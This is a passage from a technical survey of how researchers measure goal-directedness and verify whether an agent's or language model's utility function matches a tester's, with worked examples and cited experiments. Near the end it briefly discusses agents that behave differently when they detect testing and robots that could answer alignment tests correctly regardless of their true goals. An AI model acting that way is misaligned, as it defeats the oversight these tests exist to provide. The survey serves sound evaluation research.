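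An alternative explanation is that the players had accurate beliefs but couldn't work out the best strategy from them. Rawat and Rust (August 2026) find relatively little work on distinguishing the two explanations. One exception they describe is a method by William Hoiles and colleagues (2020) for agents that incur a cost to acquire information. It tests whether any combination of a utility function and an information cost fits the agent's choices and, if so, recovers both.

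## Scoring how well any utility function in a class explains an agent

An observer can answer some questions about an agent without working out its utility function. For example, a regulator may suspect that a content recommender is steering its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. It would help the regulator to know whether any utility function over those preferences predicts the recommender's behaviour much better than chance.

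In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score for how well any utility function in a class explains an agent, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior.

### The mouse and the cheese

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has −1. The score measures how well this utility function predicts the mouse's moves.

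To avoid counting only perfect agents as goal-directed, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy achieves. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single choice, these are the Boltzmann policies, one for each value of the rationality parameter β. In a Markov decision process, they are the policies of an agent with a bonus for randomising. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

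max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/|A|) ) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, the expectation is over what the agent actually does, π_β is the predicted policy and |A| is the number of actions. The first term is the log-probability that the prediction gives to the agent's action, and the second is what a random guess would get.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The Boltzmann formula predicts that it does so with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (The paper labels this policy 0.8, which is the probability.) The score is

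0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The score measures evidence against random movement. Ten trials with this mouse favour the cheese hypothesis by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, while ten typical trials with the first mouse favour it by only about 7 to 1.

### Why β is fitted

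With a fixed β, the score would depend on the arbitrary unit of utility. At β = 1, the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time would score 0.17. Doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 would represent the same preferences but make the prediction overconfident, and the score would drop to −0.13, which is worse than guessing. Fitting β removes this dependence, because halving β cancels the doubling.

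The fitted β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it. To tell the two apart, one can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

### From one utility function to a class

The score has three versions. The first is for a known utility function, as above. The second is for a parameterised class of utility functions, and is the highest score that any function in the class achieves. The third is for all utility functions of some chosen variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: one that assigns more utility to getting the cheese, one that assigns more to not getting it, and one that assigns the same to both.

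The table gives the scores of five mice for three choices of variables.

| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Direction it moves | Direction and position of the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

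Every function of the first two kinds is also of the third kind, so the last column is never lower than the others. In general, adding functions to a class never lowers its score, because the larger class still contains all the predictions of the smaller one and so its best prediction is at least as good.

The score per decision is at most ln |A| minus the policy's entropy, because no prediction beats the agent's true probabilities. A deterministic policy has zero entropy, so its limit is ln |A|. A class that contains every function of states and actions always reaches the limit, because it includes the action-copying reward. With such a class, the score measures only how predictable the agent is, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum.

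Suppose the delivery robot can affect a customer's satisfaction only through where the parcel is at noon. An observer can then rewrite any utility function over satisfaction as one over the parcel's position, by giving each position the average utility it leads to. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the robot scores at least as high for the parcel's position as for the customer's satisfaction. The observer can therefore detect a distant goal from the agent's earlier effects, but can't conclude that the agent values those effects for their own sake.

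### Two ways to exclude the copying reward

MacDermott and colleagues exclude the copying reward by leaving the agent's actions out of the variables, for example by allowing only functions of states. Suppose a robot drives clockwise round a block forever, passing corners 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. At corner 1 it chooses corner 2 over corner 4, and at corner 3 it chooses 4 over 2. If each corner's value stays fixed over time, no function of corners can make both choices strictly best. The highest-scoring function gives all four corners the same high value and everywhere else a low one, so the predicted probability of going clockwise is one half. With four directions to choose from, that scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 per step, half the maximum of 1.39.

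This protection depends on which variables the state includes. If the state includes the time, a reward for being at the right corner at the right moment predicts every turn.

The other remedy is to keep all the functions but penalise complicated ones. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent pursues a utility function, with some probability of error at each step. The paper starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

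The general theory can use a Solomonoff prior, which gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Each extra bit lowers the score by ln 2, or about 0.69, on a log scale. A correct and certain prediction of a choice between two actions raises it by the same amount, so with enough data, a complicated utility function's predictions can offset the penalty for its length.

The copying reward can also make up for its complexity penalty. Its table of the robot's actions takes 200 bits, and each correct prediction among four directions saves 2 bits compared with random movement, so 100 correct predictions offset the table. A complexity penalty can therefore exclude the copying reward only if the rival explanation is better than random movement. One such rival is a device with the same table. It makes the same predictions with about the same complexity penalty, so the copying reward scores no better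 than the device.

However, the device can also use the agent's methods. Its program can contain a route finder and the depot's address, so under a Solomonoff prior an agent can never outscore the best device by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But the agent's planning time is not penalised, so almost anything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving utility functions a weight of 2^−2ℓ.

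For a robot with an arbitrary table of turns, the device then has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the copying reward only 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. For a robot that heads for the depot, the utility function needs only the depot's 7-bit name, so the agent has a weight of 2⁻¹⁴, far more than the table's. The factor of 2 in the exponent is a choice, though, as is the programming language.

### Maximum or average

Orseau and colleagues' experiments used a much simpler class of four equally weighted goals, each a coloured balloon in a small grid. Each move a device made depended on the previous move and what was in front of the device.

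When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation over the device explanation by about 900 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the necessary 36, the odds were almost 100,000 to 1, because the longer journey supplied more evidence. The device explanation was favoured when the system ran in circles or followed walls. It was also favoured for a system that seemed to change its target halfway, unless the agent model allowed for changes of goal.

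Orseau and colleagues point out that one could say the wall follower wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list. The result therefore shows only that the device model beats the four goals tested.

This method averages over the goals, so adding goals can lower the result. If none of the new goals predicted the path to the magenta balloon, expanding the list to about 3,800 equally weighted goals would bring the odds down to even. The maximum entropy score has no such penalty for large classes because it takes the maximum over the goals.

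Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also average over reward functions. Their score is how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than from drawing a policy at random. Since these probabilities are hard to calculate, they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In random environments with ten states, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed put, which optimised policies did less often. The score depends on which reward functions are more likely to be drawn, so an agent with an unusual goal may score low.

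### Searching a class of neural networks

To find the maximum entropy score for a known utility function, MacDermott and colleagues use an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Compute the predicted policy for the current β, working backwards from the end of the run.
2. Subtract the expected utility of the predicted policy from that of the agent's actual policy.
3. Raise β if the agent does better than predicted, and lower it if the agent does worse.

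Prediction accuracy is a concave function of β with a single peak, so this procedure finds the best β. At the peak, the predicted policy achieves exactly as much utility as the agent does.

If a neural network with weights θ defines the class, the algorithm adjusts the weights at the same time. It raises the utility of outcomes the agent reaches more often than predicted and lowers the utility of those the agent reaches less often. The accuracy now usually has many peaks, and the search may stop at a low one.

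The network where the algorithm stops belongs to the class, so its score is a lower bound on the best score in the class. If the algorithm finds a score of 30, some function in the class predicts the agent at least that well. If it finds only 0.1, a function that scores 30 may not exist, or the search may have missed it. Restarting from other random weights can raise the bound but can't show that nothing better exists.

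A high score can mislead if the observer has only a few recorded runs. If a robot with no preference happens to take route A in three of four recorded runs, a fitted preference for A scores 0.13 per choice, although the true score is 0. A larger class fits such chance patterns more easily, so the observer should test the chosen function on new runs.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. Its reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The algorithm searched over the utility functions that a network with one hidden layer of 256 units can represent, where the network assigns a utility to each state.

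In one experiment, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets larger, more policies reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the true reward therefore falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The searched score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and predicts the agent's path better than the true reward does. So a high searched score doesn't mean the search has found the reward the agent was optimising.

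In the first row, the search falls short of the best score in the class. A network of this size can assign any utilities to the 40 squares, including the true ones, so the best score must be at least 37.8. The search found 34.3 on average, with a reported uncertainty of 2.6.

The other experiment added noise, so that the agent departed from its best action with a probability ε between 0.1 and 0.9. The searched score was 26.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.9 at 0.5, and about 0.1 from 0.7 upwards. The score for the true reward had already fallen to 2.4 at ε = 0.1, probably because occasional slips beside a cliff greatly reduce the agent's reward. If they bring that reward close to what a random policy would get, the fitted β is low and the predictions are little better than guesses, even though the agent takes the best action nine times in ten. The search can avoid this by finding a utility function for which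 the slips matter less.

### What the score depends on

The algorithm requires information about how other policies would perform in the agent's environment, so recordings of the agent alone are not enough. It may also be too slow for large problems, and the published experiments ran on a laptop.

The score also covers only the situations the agent usually meets. Two policies that differ in a single state can have very different scores if their actions there lead them to different places. In *Introducing Project Telos* (2025), a language model chose a direction for every square of a 9 by 9 grid. In one case, its choices made sense except that two neighbouring squares pointed at each other. An agent that entered either square would go back and forth forever, and half its moves from then on would be wrong.

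Leaving out a relevant variable can make the score misleadingly low. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 if the observer records only whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further, arguing that no such score measures an objective property of the agent. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, something yellow or a full stomach, and the score doesn't distinguish between these goals. They also imagine two mice that watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Scoring it properly requires a model of what each mouse believes about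 the other, and such models quickly become too large to compute.

The first objection is largely about identification, since goals that predict the same moves should get the same score. That objection matters to anyone who treats a high score as proof of a particular goal. But the score depends on the observer's choice of variables and behavioural model, so two observers who choose differently can both calculate it correctly and get different results.

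### Measurements on language models

A language model's most obvious actions are the words it writes, but a score over those words would be uninformative because the class would include the copying reward. Researchers have instead given language models tasks with a definite goal, which is closest to the version of the score for a known utility function.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including the maximum entropy score, confuse wanting to do something with being able to do it. They define goal-directedness as

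(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

If random towers of blocks average 15 cm, and the model builds a 17 cm tower when it could build an 18 cm one, the value is 2/3. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately and simulated the combined result.

In one task, the models had to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, using noisy height measurements. They all took fewer measurements than they did when the whole task was to estimate a height. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that had learned to keep its answers short might score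 badly because it was pursuing that goal instead.

False beliefs can also lower a score. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids, and trained a second network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one.

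This suggests that many of the errors came from a poor map rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But some matches are bound to be accidents, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The share was 88 per cent in fairly open grids and 37 per cent in mazes. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent for the reconstruction.

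In the same experiments, the model showed signs of a goal that nobody had set. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. These moves would count as noise in a score for reaching the exit, but a class that included utility functions that value the key could explain some of them.

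Other researchers fit a utility function to the model's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for multi-round games and points out that an action's value depends on how far ahead the model plans and what it expects its partner to do. An observer who gets either wrong may find that no utility function predicts the model's choices well, even if its preferences are stable.

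High scores may not carry over from one kind of behaviour to another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) studied seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest. Predictions with that accuracy, each made with 94.4 per cent probability, score about 0.48 per choice, out of a possible 0.69. Yet the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour when the outcomes served as incentives. In the discussion of a forum post, *Do LLMs Have Desires* (2026), one of the researchers behind a similar null result doubts that it arose simply because the models recognised the scenarios as artificial, since harmful outcomes in exactly the same prompts did change the models' behaviour.

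## Testing whether an agent's utility function is an acceptable one

Someone buying the delivery robot may already know what the robot's goals should be. They then only need to check that its utility function is compatible with their own, which is different from finding that function. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this check to a "driver's test". They look for a short list of questions that a tester can ask any robot and that only acceptable robots will answer correctly.

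### What counts as acceptable

Let R be the tester's reward function and R' the robot's. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-aligned if, from every state, its expected return under R is within ε of the best possible. Exact alignment means ε = 0. A robot that maximises R' exactly may follow any policy that is optimal under R', so the tester can rely on it only if every such policy is also optimal under R. Policies that are optimal under R need not all be optimal under R'. For example, if the tester doesn't mind whether the robot takes the bridge or the tunnel, a robot whose reward function favours the bridge is acceptable.

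Checking only that the tester's best policy is optimal under R' accepts too many robots. Suppose the robot has to choose between route D, which gets 3 points for speed and 1 for safety, and route E, which gets 1 for speed and 3 for safety. The tester's weights are (2, 1), so D scores 7 and E scores 5. Choosing D is optimal for every robot whose weight on speed, w₁, is at least its weight on safety, w₂. That includes a robot with weights (1, 1), which is indifferent between the routes and may well take E, and a robot that gives everything a reward of zero. The tester should therefore require w₁ > w₂.

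The same change from "at least" to "greater than" works for sequences of choices. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature when the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the tester's best policy. The robot's weights w' pass if

w' · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the tester there, and every action b that isn't. Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that satisfy this list the aligned reward polytope. The tester computes the list once and can use it for any robot, without working out how each robot would behave.

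If the tester has one best direction at each of the 100 corners, the list has 300 inequalities. Most are usually redundant, meaning that any weights that satisfy the others satisfy them too. Linear programming can find and remove the redundant ones. With two features, at most two inequalities matter, since the acceptable weights form a wedge with two edges.

### When the tester is indifferent

If every state has a single best action for the tester, a robot passes the test exactly when it is aligned. Brown and colleagues omit this condition when they state that passing is sufficient for alignment, but their proof requires it.

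Suppose the tester assigns a reward of 5 to driving straight home from the depot, 0 to stopping at the post office, and 4 to driving home from there, whether by the main road or through the park. At γ = 0.9, the post office trip is worth 3.6, so the robot should drive straight home. The tester's best policy must still include a choice at the post office, say the main road. Now suppose a robot has the same rewards as the tester, except that it assigns 10 to driving home through the park. It satisfies the inequality at the depot, because 5 > 0.9 × 4, and no inequality compares the main road with the park, because the tester values them equally. The robot therefore passes the test, but it then stops at the post office and drives home through the park, for a return of 9 by its own rewards and 3.6 by the tester's.

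The tester can close this gap by writing out the inequalities for every way of breaking the ties, but this stricter list can fail an acceptable robot. If the tester likes A and B equally and prefers both to C, a robot that ranks the three A, C, B will always choose A, but it fails the inequality between B and C.

### Two questions about an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the test with a robot on a small island. The tester's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the test's assumptions. The tester asks whether the robot would rather go to the goal than visit more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

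On a simpler island, two answers can settle every choice. Suppose it has one row of land with the goal at its end, and one row of water alongside. Let γ = 0.9.

1. Standing next to the goal, would the robot rather enter it now or wait one step? Entering now is better if goal > land + 0.9 × goal, which simplifies to 0.1 × goal > land.
2. Would it rather reach the goal after one more square of land or one more square of water? Land is better if land > water.

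The first answer implies that the robot always prefers to be closer to the goal. Going through the water never shortens the trip here, so the second answer is enough to ensure that the robot stays out of the water, or leaves it by the quickest route if it starts there.

The verdict holds only for this island. A robot with rewards of 50 for the goal, −1 for land and −2 for water passes both questions. On another island, swimming across one square of water might replace walking over five squares of land. The robot values the swim at −2 + 0.9 × 50 = 43 and the walk at about 25, so it swims, but the tester values the swim at −5. A tester who knows all the islands in advance can combine their inequalities into one longer list, as Brown and colleagues suggest.

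### What each kind of question costs

The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask about. Let Φ now be the table that lists the features of every state, and let d be the largest number of states that one action can lead to. For the delivery robot d = 2, because it either moves or, if the pavement is blocked, stays where it was.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed | With 2 features | With one feature per corner |
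|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a state | at most rank(Φ) | 2 | 100 |
| Its value functions | at most rank(Φ)(d + 1) | 6 | 300 |
| Its preferences between trajectories | depends on the trajectories | 2 in the island example, which has 3 features | no fixed number |
| Its actions | no finite number is enough | – | – |

Asking for the weights counts as one question, although the answer may contain 100 numbers. Rewards for individual states give linear equations in the weights, and the rank of Φ is the number of independent equations available. It can't exceed the number of features k, but if every state has its own parameter, k is the number of states and the tester has to ask about all of them. Value functions cost more because the tester has to work back to each reward from one value of Q and up to d values of V:

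R'(s) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a)V(s').

Each preference between two trajectories gives one inequality, so a tester who can find suitable pairs needs only one pair for each inequality that matters. A tester who uses random pairs can get close with a logarithmic number of them. This argument comes from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which shows that the set of remaining weights shrinks exponentially, on average, as random rankings accumulate. If each answer halved the set, seven answers would leave less than 1 per cent of it. Random pairs also tend to make the test too strict, because many compare two bad trajectories, which an acceptable robot may rank differently from the tester. When Brown and colleagues tried long tests of randomly generated questions, almost no robot passed.

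### Watching what the robot does

Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch actions and knows nothing else about the policy. A robot that goes the wrong way at some corner one time in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes there in 100 trials, and more trials lower this chance but never to zero. Assuming that the robot maximises some reward function doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is indifferent between the right and wrong actions may happen to choose the right one.

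A tester who could read the exact action probabilities would need to check each state only once. That is practical for 100 corners but not for a robot that steers by camera images. There is probably no shortcut that always works, either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Yao (2025) that checking whether an expressive policy meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings, which means no known method is fast in every case.

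Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the states in which to watch the robot:

- states where the best action is much better than the average one;
- states along the trajectories that would best teach a learner the tester's reward function;
- states that produce the inequalities that matter.

In random grid worlds, the teaching trajectories detected nearly all misaligned robots. A test built from the states behind the inequalities was shorter but missed more of them. The first rule produced many redundant questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function stayed equally simple.

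### Two environments for any reward function

Brown and colleagues also have a test that needs no features. It covers every reward function over states and aims to verify the robot in all environments with those states, whatever the actions and transition probabilities. The gambles come from Amin and Singh's procedure for inferring a reward function, but here the tester already knows what odds to offer.

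Put both reward functions on a scale where the worst corner gets 0 and the best gets 1, and choose a tolerance δ. At every other corner, the robot again chooses between staying and gambling, this time on the tester's best and worst corners. In the first environment, the chance of reaching the best corner equals the tester's reward for the present corner minus δ, and the robot should stay. In the second, the chance equals that reward plus δ, and the robot should gamble. (The tester rounds chances below 0 or above 1 to those limits.)

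Suppose the tester assigns a corner a reward of 0.6 and δ = 0.05. To pass, the robot must turn down a 55 per cent chance of the best corner and accept a 65 per cent chance, so its own reward for the corner must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. A robot that values the corner at 0.7 would turn down both chances and fail.

The tester doesn't need to find the robot's best and worst corners first. If the robot turns down the worse odds and accepts the better ones, it can't prefer the tester's worst corner to the tester's best, and its rewards for the other corners must lie between its rewards for those two.

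Inference took 21 environments for the 100 corners, and that number grows like log|S| + log(1/ε). Checking takes two environments for a city of any size, because the tester already knows which small interval is acceptable for each reward and only has to try its two ends. Checking has a proportionally smaller advantage if we count the robot's individual choices. Its two environments contain 196 choices for the 100 corners, compared with almost 900 for inference, and both numbers grow with the city.

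A robot that passes may overrate its own plan by up to δ at each step and underrate the tester's by the same amount, so the tester loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 1, and the largest possible return is 10. Brown and colleagues state the guarantee as a fixed loss for all discount factors, which is too strong, because the same answers give a bound of 10 at γ = 0.99. But the bound is 10 per cent of the largest possible return in both cases.

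The theorem needs two further qualifications. A robot that is indifferent between all corners can pass the test by luck, and the proof misses this case because it divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for such a robot. Failing the test also doesn't prove a robot is misaligned. A robot that values a corner at 0.7 instead of 0.6 may still make every choice correctly in any district it will ever work in.

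The test requires the tester to know their own reward for every state, make a street lead across town with a probability of exactly 0.55, and see the robot's entire policy. It also requires the robot to know the odds, maximise exactly, and keep the same reward function in both environments.

### Testing on a sample

A tester who doesn't need certainty can draw situations at random and check what the robot does in each. If the robot makes an unacceptable choice in more than 5 per cent of situations, the probability that it gets through 59 random ones without a mistake is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the VC dimension of the class of utility functions. Learning a class of dimension 10 to the same standard takes about 260 choices, ignoring constants, because the observer has to rule out many candidates at once, while the tester has only one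 robot to check.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) extends this to testers who can't write down a single utility function but can list many separate requirements. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations and another might concern ordinary driving. Each has its own measure of loss, source of situations and threshold. The tester draws new requirements at random and compares how badly the system violates them with how badly it violates the ones used in training. Under the paper's simplest method, estimating this gap to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes at most 3,506 new requirements with ten examples of each, however complicated the system is.

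The system must be fixed before the tester draws the requirements, or it could adapt to them. The result also concerns an average over requirements, so a system can do well while failing a few very important ones. Brown and colleagues' inequalities cover every state, but only for robots that satisfy their assumptions.

### Early experiments

In the grid worlds, asking for weights or for preferences between trajectories identified every misaligned robot. This suggests that the code works but adds little to the theorem, because the simulated robots satisfied all its assumptions.

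Testing is harder when the tester can't write down a reward function. Brown and colleagues ask such a tester to compare pairs of trajectories, then infer the reward function's weights from the answers. They drop the questions where the two trajectories seem almost equally good, remove redundant ones, and put the rest to the robot. Any mistake about what the tester wants carries over into the test.

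The researchers tried this in a driving simulator, where a program with a hidden reward function played the tester. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons the program had answered. Asking the program for more than 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little. However, the researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward function on a much longer list of similar questions, so the six questions predicted the robot's answers to that list, not how it drove.

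In a pilot with human preferences, the best accuracy across a range of settings for ε was 72 per cent, where guessing would have scored about 50. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and labelled each candidate reward function by looking at one trajectory that was optimal for it. They acknowledge that a reward function that looks reasonable on that trajectory may be bad in states the trajectory doesn't visit. It is too early to say how well such tests work with real people.

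### From a verdict to a score

A designer who is still adjusting a reward function needs to know whether the latest version is closer to acceptable, and a yes-or-no verdict can't show that. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore measure how closely a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of trajectories. Without ties, their score is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total. Agreement on 12 pairs out of 15 gives 0.6. They also object to defining alignment by optimal policies alone, because an agent that is still learning follows worse policies much of the time, and the reward function should rank those correctly too.

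Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of runs when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, so both averages are very uncertain.

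Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used a similar score to filter reward functions that a language model had written for a racing game. The score predicted which of two trained agents a vision-language model would prefer, but it was clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. Six questions were enough in the earlier case, with a linear class and a tester who never contradicted itself, whereas the racing rewards were arbitrary programs. People who knew the game agreed with each other on only 78.54 per cent of pairs, so even a sensible driver would often fail a strict test based on one person's answers.

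False answers do less damage when learning a reward function than when testing one, because later answers can outweigh them. For example, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) removes candidate reward functions a batch of preferences at a time and tolerates some false preferences. A short test with no redundant questions has no other answers to make up for a false one.

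A robot can also run a version of the check on itself. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot learning from demonstrations computes a high-confidence bound on how much it might lose under the person's unknown reward function, and uses the bound to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. The bound is reliable only to the extent that the robot's assumptions about the person are accurate.

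### Shared features, rational agents and honest answers

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the robot's and the tester's utility functions are linear in the same features. Suppose the tester wants speed to count for more than safety, and checks that the robot chooses the faster route A over the safer route B. In a district where each route's toll equals its safety score, a robot that cares more about safety than speed can still pass, because its dislike of tolls offsets its preference for safety. Once the city abolishes tolls, that robot chooses B. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can come from a neural network, that robots can learn to notice when a feature is missing, and that an approximate test may still be useful. Those are good reasons to try the test, but its guarantee doesn't hold when the assumption fails.

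A tester can look for missing or misused features by asking the robot to explain itself. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose training data includes people crossing the road with dogs, but never a dog alone. The car may have learned to stop only for the combination. If its explanation of the reward for a scene with both attributes little of that reward to the dog, the tester can spot the problem before the car meets a dog alone. The tester then picks the best of the explanations generated from candidate reward functions, and the car updates its own reward function. For a linear reward function, one type of explanation in the paper is the list of weights, so a single correct explanation is enough to determine the reward function, as in the first row of the table.

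The assumption that the robot maximises its reward exactly is important because its preferences don't show how well it plans. A robot may correctly prefer land to water and still misjudge where its next step will take it. Even with exactly the tester's reward function, a Boltzmann-rational robot sometimes takes worse actions, so it can be ε-aligned but never exactly aligned, unless all its options are always equally good. If it also answers each question correctly only 95 per cent of the time, it will fail a six-question test about one time in four.

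Finally, the tester must assume that the robot answers honestly, or acts in the test environments as it would anywhere else. A robot that knows the tester's reward function can work out the right answers whatever its own reward function is. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if an agent's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested, passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that it is one of the agents that behave acceptably under those tests, and some of those agents may behave differently elsewhere.

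## Inferring and verifying what a language model optimises

Developers usually know which reward they used to train a language model, but the trained model may optimise something else. Researchers have therefore tried to infer a reward or utility function from the replies of such models. In this setting, the prompt is the state and the reply is the action. There are too many possible replies to observe the whole policy, so the data usually consist of comparisons between two replies or two outcomes.

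### One free constant for every prompt

The standard behavioural model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If replies x and y to prompt p have rewards R(p, x) and R(p, y), the probability that x wins is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(p, x) − R(p, y)])).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with α as the rationality parameter. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding any number c(p) to the reward of every reply to prompt p leaves it unchanged. Suppose two replies to a cooking question have rewards 2 and 1, and two replies to a medical question have rewards 12 and 11. The comparison probabilities would be the same if the medical replies had rewards −8 and −9. Even unlimited comparisons therefore leave c(p) undetermined for each prompt.

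These constants don't affect the usual method of training, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π₀. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the best policy is

π(x | p) = π₀(x | p) exp(R(p, x)/λ) / Z(p),

where Z(p) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(p) to the rewards multiplies the exponential and Z(p) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. The constants do matter to someone who wants to block every reply with a reward below zero, because the zero may mean something different for each prompt.

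An observer can remove most of this freedom by considering only reward functions that depend on the reply alone. If two such functions fit every comparison, and the comparisons link all the replies, they differ by the same constant on every reply.

### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) restricts the class in this way. The researchers tested their method on language models whose training reward they knew. They trained an "expert" model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, the expert and the original baseline model each wrote a continuation of about 20 tokens (short pieces of text). The method treats the expert's continuation as preferred to the baseline's.

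Nobody chose between the two texts, but the formula for the best policy justifies this treatment. If someone shuffles the texts x and y, the odds that x is the expert's are

[π(x | p) / π₀(x | p)] / [π(y | p) / π₀(y | p)] = exp([R(x) − R(y)]/λ),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with α = 1/λ. This is exact if training reached the best policy and the baseline was the reference model.

The same formula limits what the audit can find. The reward λ ln(π/π₀) fits any two models perfectly, much as the action-copying reward fits any policy. It also describes only how the expert differs from the baseline, so if both models flatter users equally, the flattery cancels out and the audit will not detect it.

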